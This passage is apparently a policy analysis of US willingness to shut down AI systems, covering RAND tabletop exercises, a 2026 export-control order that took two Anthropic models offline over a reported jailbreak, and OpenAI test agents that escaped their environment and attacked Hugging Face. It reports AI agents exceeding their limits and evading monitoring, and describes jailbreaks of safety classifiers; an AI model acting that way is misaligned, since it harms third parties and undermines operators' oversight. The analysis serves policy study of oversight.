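In all four runs, players wanted to shut down equipment the attackers might have infected and to disconnect critical infrastructure. Some proposals applied directly to AI compute. Players thought isolating data centers that might be compromised made sense no matter who was responsible. After the AI agents were confirmed as the attackers, they discussed measures ranging from cutting off a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

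Exercise players doubted that the government could carry out a shutdown. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether anyone could coordinate a shutdown with all the companies involved. They wanted physical off switches, manual backups and a plan written in advance.

By the time the players were stopping machines, 26 people had already died. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a 0-to-5 warning scale for loss of control. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. At level 5, the means of control have failed, corrective measures don't work and the harm is widespread. The second half of the RAND game fits level 5. Even a leader with a 41% threshold would have passed it by then, so the players' willingness to stop is weak evidence of how they would respond to a strange log entry at an American company.

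### China as suspect and as partner

China came up in every run of the exercise, but mostly as a possible attacker. The players first asked who was responsible, and their answers led to responses they considered incompatible.

| Suspected attacker | Response players favored | Part China would play |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
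| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

Smith and colleagues describe no player who opposed a shutdown for fear of losing the US lead in AI. The rivalry was still dangerous because officials who already see China as the main threat could blame it for something an AI system had done, then mobilize against it when they needed its help. Framing AI as a race could therefore delay a shutdown without changing anyone's threshold for ordering one, because leaders would not be considering whether to stop an AI system.

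Once players knew that AI agents were responsible, all four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing and ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. In every run, some players wanted to keep developing AI for cyberdefense, arguing that only AI could defend against attacks like these. A president who accepted that argument might shut down some data centers and protect others.

Kokotajlo has described more cooperation in the AI Futures Project's own games. He found the treaty at the end of the 2026 scenario a bit too fast and too optimistic, but said that sudden upheaval followed by a grand agreement happens quite often in his group's exercises. He didn't say how many ended this way. A treaty in a game shows that players will sometimes stop if a rival stops too, which is easier than stopping alone.

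Other RAND exercises are about misuse, where a model does what a dangerous person wants. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing members of a cabinet. In that game, criminals carried out cyberattacks with a frontier model that the players' own government had backed.

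The European design gives players a stake in the AI they might have to withdraw, whereas no player in Robot Insurgency had a stake in the rogue agents. Ministers who have backed a national AI champion may hesitate to withdraw its model, much as Trump might hesitate to shut down Stargate. But when criminals misuse a model, officials can try to block the criminals and leave the model running, an option they don't have when the model itself is the problem.

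### What the public might accept

In *AI 2027*, most Americans support negotiating a pause, but the president then rejects it. Players in two of the RAND runs discussed public opinion mainly as something to manage. At first they wanted to prevent panic. After the AI agents were identified, some suggested asking civilians to destroy dangerous machines, and others feared that crowds would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

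A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario thought it overestimated the public's interest in AI. The reader argued that news of a misaligned model would make headlines for a day and then people would move on. The comment cited a Searchlight Institute survey in which only 28% of respondents correctly said that ChatGPT answers questions by predicting the next word, while 45% thought it looks up the answer in a database. The reader also cited a survey of 2,400 people in which hardly anyone had heard of Anthropic.

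These figures measure knowledge, not willingness to stop. A voter doesn't need to know how a model works to want a dangerous one switched off, just as people near Savannah River didn't need to understand tritium production to object to reactor accidents. But people who know little about AI may rely more on politicians and companies to tell them whether a warning is serious, which would make it easier for a president to play the warning down or to act on it.

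To predict support for a shutdown, a pollster would have to describe a specific one, including how strong the evidence for it was, what would stop and for how long, and whether China would continue. Someone who opposes a national pause while China races ahead might accept losing access to one company's newest model for two weeks. A general question about slowing AI down would not distinguish between these cases.

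Officials' own thresholds may be easier to measure. In October 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology and the Future of Life Institute launched the AI Risk Barometer, partly to find out how much risk policymakers will accept in return for AI's benefits. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst outcome should make loss of control a national security priority, but officials could set a much higher threshold for a shutdown.

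### From stated choices to real ones

Exercises probably make people look more willing to shut AI down than they would be in office. Players lose nothing by switching off imaginary robots, no company threatens to sue them, and the game ends in two hours. RAND invited many of its players because they worked on AI or had shown an interest in it, and they knew the exercise was about advanced AI, so they were more ready than most officials to believe that an AI system was to blame. Smith and colleagues use the games to find out what officials would need to know and be able to do in a crisis, and the results are more reliable for that. Four separate groups all said they couldn't tell who had attacked them or how to shut down the right machines, and real officials would probably have the same trouble.

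Public statements may err in the other direction, because an official who expects to bargain with Beijing has a reason not to promise that the United States would stop first, whatever he would do in private. Vance's uncertainty is more informative than a slogan about winning because his critics could use it against him, but he was answering a question about an unnamed system without any specific evidence.

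The Cold War reactor closures show that officials may not do what they say or plan to do. In July 1986 the Energy Department opposed closing the N Reactor, but five months later it announced the shutdown. In 1988 the department's safety chief privately decided to close the P reactor but never issued the order.

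## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On the evening of Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most capable models for all customers worldwide, hours after the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from using them. The Trump administration had spent the previous 17 months removing obstacles to American AI, but its order forced a leading American model off the market three days after its release. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

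### The Pentagon dispute and a Korean telecom company

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using the company's models (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). It also labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before given an American business. The label kept the models out of the armed forces and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

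In January, Hegseth's Pentagon had wanted the newest commercial models within 30 days of their release, but it gave up a leading supplier rather than accept two limits on use. Fear of falling behind China did not stop the government from giving up a top American model, although in this case it was resisting a safeguard rather than asking for one.

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it to a small group of American technology and financial firms so that they could fix their own flaws before hackers found them. The administration later approved 111 more organizations, many of them overseas. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 others, and the administration suspected one of them, a South Korean telecom company, of having ties to China. News reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which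 said there was no basis for linking it with China.

The White House told Axios that it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls over such a case a couple of weeks before the June order (*They screwed us*, 2026). In the same article, a source close to Anthropic said it had cut off the telecom company without any threat. The National Security Agency (NSA) was also pressing for emergency export controls before the new models came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. So officials were already worried about China getting access to Anthropic's models before anyone reported a hole in the new safeguards.

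### A voluntary testing order

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He had abruptly postponed signing a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

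The director of the NSA would decide which models the framework covered, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The framework would not cover a model that deceived its own developer but was poor at hacking.

Trump's order still promised to enhance "global AI dominance", and it said that nothing in its section on frontier models authorized mandatory licensing. An analysis in Just Security pointed out that the administration would have needed a new law or an existing statute to impose licensing, and that the order did not invoke a statute for this. Ten days later, the Commerce Department invoked an existing one.

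### From a phone call to a withdrawal

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted organizations doing defensive cybersecurity. The safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards.

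Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found one, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call scheduled for another subject, and they suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

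The warning came from Amazon, an outside company that had been able to test the model, and it reached the White House partly by luck. If a misaligned model were running only inside its developer's data center, no outside company would be there to test it.

The two sides disagree about what happened on June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to Trump, said chief executive Dario Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The Anthropic source denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem. Trump agreed with the concern before his team imposed the restrictions, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables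 new AI model after White House security directive*.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

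Despite the race with China, the administration did not wait for strong evidence. It acted about a day after Jassy's call, on a finding it had described to the company only orally.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, called the jailbreak narrow. The company said the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor software flaws, all already known. It argued that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding was disproportionate, and that applying the same standard would halt nearly all new frontier models. Anthropic had said at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

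Anthropic's later tests supported this account. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software ask every day. If Anthropic's test results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 protected no one from this technique, since a Chinese model could produce the same results.

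Sacks thought the jailbreak was much more serious and compared what it unlocked to a working cyberweapon. An official told Axios that the administration was not pursuing other companies' models, which can also be jailbroken, because they were less capable than Mythos and jailbreaking them was therefore less dangerous. That distinction is sensible, but it justifies the order only if the jailbreak gave access to the dangerous abilities, and Anthropic says it did not. The administration could still argue that one flaw in the safeguards made others more likely.

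In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he cited the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, S&P Global (2026) reported. According to Anthropic, researchers from that center tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. It is hard to believe that the jailbreak alone led to the order, even though a model this capable can still pose an unacceptable risk with strong safeguards. The earlier alarm over the Korean company probably contributed.

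### Why an export rule worked as an off switch

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department impose a license requirement on a single company immediately. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers he cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows controls on items that pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.

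The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but Kessler said this kind of letter did not need their approval. Lutnick faced a looser test and needed fewer people to agree than the Energy Department's safety chief did in 1988. The safety chief could order a reactor shut down only for a "clear and present danger", and his order never went out.

Lawyers doubted that using a model over the internet is an export at all. The customer sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. The bureau had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests the House thought existing law did not cover it. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy some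 of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a practice known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that reply weak, because the rules do not treat merely potential access to a technology as a release.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal framework plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

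Even if the order was lawful, the same power might not stop a misaligned system. Export rules control who gets access to a technology. An American company that ran a suspect model in its own data center, with only American staff using it, would not be exporting anything. Lutnick's letter shut off the models for all customers because Anthropic could not separate its American customers from its foreign ones. But a company knows which of its employees are foreign, so the letter did not require Anthropic to stop its American staff from using the models.

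### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks had reached an impasse. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites Axios reporting that an official had said the models should stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were better protected, perhaps within a few weeks. If so, the administration may have intended a short delay from the start.

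On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He noted "significant progress" but kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
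|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | Vetted partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | Approved US organizations |
| July 1 | The public, worldwide | Approved US organizations, with wider access under discussion |

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the license requirement if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it interrupts harmless programming work more often.

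Anthropic published its own list of commitments, which included giving the government earlier access to new models, sharing information about jailbreaks quickly, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. None of them mentions a model that works against its own developer. The company had raised that danger two days before the order, when Amodei called for mandatory outside testing for several risks, including loss of control, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

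The sequence in which the models returned is the clearest sign that officials feared hostile users rather than a misaligned model. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, and it went to organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The government could vet those users, but giving them the model would have been reckless if officials had suspected that the model itself was misaligned.

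### A grudge against Anthropic

Some critics thought the administration was punishing a company it disliked. An official told Axios that "everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor", and a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that resolving the dispute might depend on the company changing its attitude. Hegseth celebrated the order and said it proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. No one reported at the time that the bureau had sent a similar letter to any other developer.

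A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated to the order, and some of the evidence supports this. Bessent, who took Jassy's call, had helped repair relations with Anthropic that spring. The Pentagon had objected to the company's restrictions on its models, while the Commerce Department thought the restrictions were too easy to get around. The administration also restored both models in under three weeks, which suggests it was not treating Anthropic as an enemy.

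Officials' dislike of Anthropic probably affected how the order came about more than whether they were worried. They had little patience with Anthropic's argument that the jailbreak was minor, and might have given a company they trusted longer to fix it. If so, the June order shows how the administration treats a developer it distrusts, and the administration might be slower to stop one it likes.

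### GPT-5.6 and the licensing debate

OpenAI had much better relations with the White House, but it also had to wait. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that the government had asked for this and that such a process should not become the "long-term default". Sam Altman called it "bad news". On July 8 the administration approved a broad launch, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

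This was a delayed release, the mildest level of stopping, and it lasted about 12 days. It makes a pure grudge against Anthropic less likely and suggests that the administration was improvising a licensing system. OpenAI agreed to a request, but it had just seen an order take a competitor's models offline. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he used the language of a licensing office, saying the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

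Transformer called the result the worst version of a licensing system, because officials acted after the release and had no agreed threshold for danger. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that even the administration did not seem to know what a company had to do to win approval. In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank harshly critical of Trump, conceded that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate and that another administration could have done something similar. It wanted Congress to give presidents clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to court review.

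Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set by law, and that Lutnick's order did not meet that standard.

The three explanations are compatible. Officials could have been worried about cyberattacks and annoyed with Anthropic, and have used the most readily available legal tool because Congress had not given them a better one. Under any of these explanations, the wish to beat China did not prevent the government from stopping the models. This refutes the strong version of the argument in its broadest form. It does not refute the narrower claim that possible misalignment would not lead a government that sees AI as a race to stop a system.

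Without clear rules, a developer that finds troubling behavior in its own model may now expect that telling the government will lead to an unpredictable order and damage its stock market listing. That gives it a reason to keep quiet, though nobody has shown that a company has done so.

### Complaints that China would gain

Critics of the order used the same argument as opponents of a shutdown. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Fortune that anything that stops technological development will leave the United States behind. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, said that Chinese competitors were gaining ground and that Chinese systems with fewer safeguards would probably match Fable 5 within months. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the new limits could let Chinese rivals win at both developing and selling AI.

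On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evidence behind his decision and the standard he had applied. One of them, Sam Liccardo, had cited the race with China as a reason not to slow AI. They also wrote in the letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), that the department needed to be clearer if policy was to preserve American leadership in AI. They did not demand that Lutnick lift the controls at once.

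The order harmed the United States somewhat, but it probably had little effect on its lead over China. Anthropic's foreign researchers lost access to its best models for a while, which may have slowed some of its work. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running, as did its competitors' models, and no data center closed. Even if all American AI development had stopped for the full 18 days, the delay would have used up only about 5% of the 12-month lead that Vance claimed in 2025.

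The damage to foreign customers' trust could last longer. William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, wrote in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict American controls had pushed buyers toward foreign suppliers of satellites, encryption and semiconductors. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Axios that the order undercut the administration's program to sell American AI abroad (*AI+ Government*, 2026). He also found it baffling that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would bar Britain from the best American models (post quoted in thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude*).

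Administration officials knew about this cost. "Our number one priority is innovation but our hands were tied," one told Axios.

### When fear of China lowers the threshold

Rivalry with China was probably one cause of the order. Officials had threatened export controls over a suspected Chinese connection, and Lutnick relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence. Under the formula for the stopping threshold, fear of China can make a leader reluctant to stop one system but quick to stop another.

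In the earlier examples, stopping a system always left China's chance of taking the lead the same or made it higher. Suppose instead that leaving Fable 5 online would help Chinese hackers and raise that chance from 10% to 11%, while withdrawing it for a few weeks would keep the chance at 10%. So r₀ is 0.11 and r₁ is 0.10. Let p now be the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack, with a loss of 100 and an economic cost of stopping of 1, as before. For a leader who sets the loss from a Chinese lead at 50, the threshold is

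$$\frac{1 + (0.10 - 0.11)\times 50}{100 - 0.11\times 50} \approx 0.5\%.$$

For a leader who sets that loss at 90, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, and he needs less evidence the more he fears China.

Fear of China would usually have the opposite effect if a misaligned system were running inside an American company. China gains nothing from such a system unless it steals a copy, so a leader who fears China has no extra reason to switch it off and may worry that the United States will lose its lead by doing so. The administration did not face that choice in June, but it came closer in July, when OpenAI's own agents escaped.

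## The response to OpenAI's escaped agents, July and August 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do this. They were looking for answers to a test of their hacking ability.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the agents' actions as misaligned with the tasks the company had given them. In June, officials had withdrawn two Anthropic models because they feared what hostile users might do with them. In July, they faced a system that had already acted against its operators' intent, but no public record shows a federal agency ordering OpenAI to stop a model, a training run or a facility.

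### Two months of missed warnings

The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and on a research model that the company never meant to sell. The research model caused most of the damage.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent reaching the internet without permission |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security investigation after agents cause an outage, then resumes testing |
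| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face, whose security team stops them |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an unidentified AI agent hacked it |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start halting test runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. Even if it had, the bureau probably knew only that someone's AI had hacked a company.

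OpenAI could switch the agents off once it knew what they were doing, so this wasn't loss of control in the strict sense. But it had missed several chances to find out. The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the importance of what another team had seen in May. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI's security systems had also flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and that the company let testing continue after each alert.

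Something similar happened at Savannah River, where reports of reactor accidents could stop at a regional office. OpenAI blames its delay on poor monitoring and escalation, not on competition, though competition may still have contributed. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI agents, told Reuters that the attack should raise questions about how much companies will spend on security while they race one another. Whatever the cause, the longest delay came before any public official had a decision to make.

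### What OpenAI stopped on its own

OpenAI began halting the test runs on July 19. It then deactivated and encrypted the research model and cut off its own researchers' access, according to an update to its first disclosure (OpenAI (2026)). It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it planned to release.

That pause lasted two weeks. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time the company had paused part of its AI development over safety. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued. On August 26, five weeks after the disclosure, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

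Some of this was a response to hacking ability rather than misalignment. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. Another unreleased model, Astra, which had no part in the attack, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's safety policy, and the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level.

The pause still shows that a leading company will halt its most important training for weeks without a promise that competitors will do the same. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the industry needed tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries, but OpenAI did not wait for them. The pause also cost OpenAI money. The new safeguards add about 20% to the computing that some parts of training need, and experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation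 alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

OpenAI also now gives staff 30 minutes to establish that one of its monitors' most severe alerts is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Commercial nuclear plants already had a similar rule in 1988. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

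### Monitoring, letters and a secret framework

In the White House's first public response, on July 23, an official said that Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed on the disclosure and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

Six days later a reporter asked Trump about controls on AI. "We're looking at controls," he said, but added that he didn't want to restrict companies so much that "all of a sudden we come in second to China" (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*). On July 30 a group of AI policy advocates asked him, in a letter published by ARI (2026), to open an investigation with independent auditors.

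Members of Congress from both parties demanded explanations:

- On July 31 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Altman for a briefing. Their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), expressed concern that OpenAI had failed to detect the attack as it happened.
- On August 3 five Democratic senators asked the administration what standards and legal powers it would use to restrict AI models (Senator Schiff's office (2026)).
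- On August 10 a group of 29 House Democrats pressed OpenAI for answers, and the group called for hearings, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026).
- In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, opened an investigation. He called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not acted more drastically once its researchers knew that agents had gone rogue, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

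None of these members had the power to switch anything off. They could ask for documents and hold hearings, which might lead to a shutdown later. The hearings on Savannah River, for example, helped keep the reactors there closed.

On August 3 the White House said it had finished the voluntary testing framework that Trump had ordered in June. It would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials showed it to invited companies the next day but did not let them photograph it. In September Axios reported that the final version had no process for companies to publicly report harm done by unreleased models, the kind of harm that had just occurred at Hugging Face.

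Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended this light approach at a security conference in August. He said formal regulation would "strangle growth, development, and innovation" and would be out of date within 48 hours, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026).

The government may have privately asked OpenAI for the pauses. The company was seeking government approval to release its most powerful model, and Altman was due to meet officials at the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department in the last week of July (Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026)), so officials had leverage even without a formal order. But when the government asked OpenAI in June to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the company announced the request. In July and August it presented the pauses as its own decision.

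### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

On July 23 Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, which would let the government order an AI system shut down. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system they offer to others, if the system took more than $100 million of computing to develop. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

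Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access and shut the system down. Under the bill, the Secretary would also have to consider requiring a series of milder steps for use when there is evidence of a "credible risk". A company might slow a model down, give it less computing power, disable one of its abilities, suspend it or move its work to an older version.

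A government order requires more than a credible risk. The Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred. Any one of four events would qualify:

- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- it hides an ability, intention or action from monitoring
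- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last two need not cause any harm, so the bill would allow an early stop in some cases. But it would not help a Secretary who thought a model had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if none of these events had happened yet. The stopping threshold assumes that a leader can act on a probability alone, which the bill would not allow.

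The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident and could go as far as a full shutdown. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, after which the company could treat silence as a refusal. Anthropic had no such timetable in June. A company under an order could also go to a federal appeals court.

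Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. OpenAI's data center in Abilene loses about $17 million of its value a day if Epoch AI's cost estimate is right and the site wears out over five years. The maximum fine is slightly higher, so it might make a company obey an order that idled even a site that large, but it might not if obeying would also lose the company its best customers.

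### Would the bill have covered Hugging Face?

Lieu and Moran presented their bill as a response to the attack, but it is unclear whether it would have applied. The bill covers four kinds of incident, and only when they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they escaped. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers could dispute this for weeks.

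OpenAI could also argue that the bill doesn't give the government power over the research model. The bill covers companies that sell access to a powerful system, which would include OpenAI because of its other models, but only OpenAI's own staff used this one. The bill doesn't expressly mention halting a training run either.

The draft probably has these gaps because its sponsors were writing about models that customers use and didn't yet know that an internal model had escaped. It is date-stamped July 13, the day the attack ended and eight days before OpenAI disclosed it.

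The bill also gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it. OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity on July 19 and told the public two days later. Under the bill, it could have waited until August 3 to report it.

The U.S. House's official record lists the bill as introduced, the first stage of the process. In August, Representative Lieu said that Congress needed to pass it in 2026 (Representative Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and someone will have to introduce it again.

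Even if the bill became law, a president who feared falling behind China could tell the Secretary not to order a stop, because the bill says that the Secretary "may" order one and never requires it.

### Brakes that make cars go faster

Supporters of the bill cited the race as a reason to pass it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Representative Lieu's office, quotes Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." Beall argued that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers from those who can't. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said that guaranteeing American leadership in AI required the means and legal power to deactivate dangerous systems.

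On this argument, the race matters, but being able to stop does not mean losing it. In terms of the stopping threshold, a tested off switch lowers the economic cost of a stop, because a company that has rehearsed can shut down one system without breaking the others. This is a good reason to build an off switch, but a much weaker reason to expect the United States to use it, since a government that thinks China is about to overtake it may still choose not to stop. The bill's sponsors cited a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down, but that is also much weaker evidence that the ability would be used.

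The five Democratic senators similarly argued that sudden, unexplained restrictions like the June order push customers toward Chinese models, which seem cheaper and more predictable. They also pointed out that Hugging Face had to investigate the attack with a Chinese model because leading American models refused to help with the forensic work. But they did not object to every restriction. They asked for public rules that would let the government act quickly on real risks, so by then the race with China was being used to argue for better shutdown powers as well as against having any.

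### June and July compared

The same administration, in the same race, had taken two Anthropic models offline about a day after a phone call.

| | June: Anthropic | July: OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What worried officials | Hostile users might get past a model's safeguards | Agents had attacked a company unprompted |
| When they learned of it | Before any reported attack | Eight days after the attack ended |
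| Where the models were running | With customers | Inside OpenAI, though GPT-5.6 Sol also had customers |
| Who stopped them | The Commerce Department, through Anthropic | OpenAI |

*When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, calls the July incident "qualitatively different" because the models planned an attack on their own initiative. On the evidence alone, the government should have been more alarmed in July. There are three main explanations for why it did not issue an order.

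#### The danger had passed

By July 21 Hugging Face had expelled the agents and OpenAI had halted the test runs. OpenAI also quarantined the research model. Switching that model off would have prevented nothing, so even a leader with no fear of China and a threshold of 1% had no reason to order it. This is enough to explain why no leader ordered the research model switched off.

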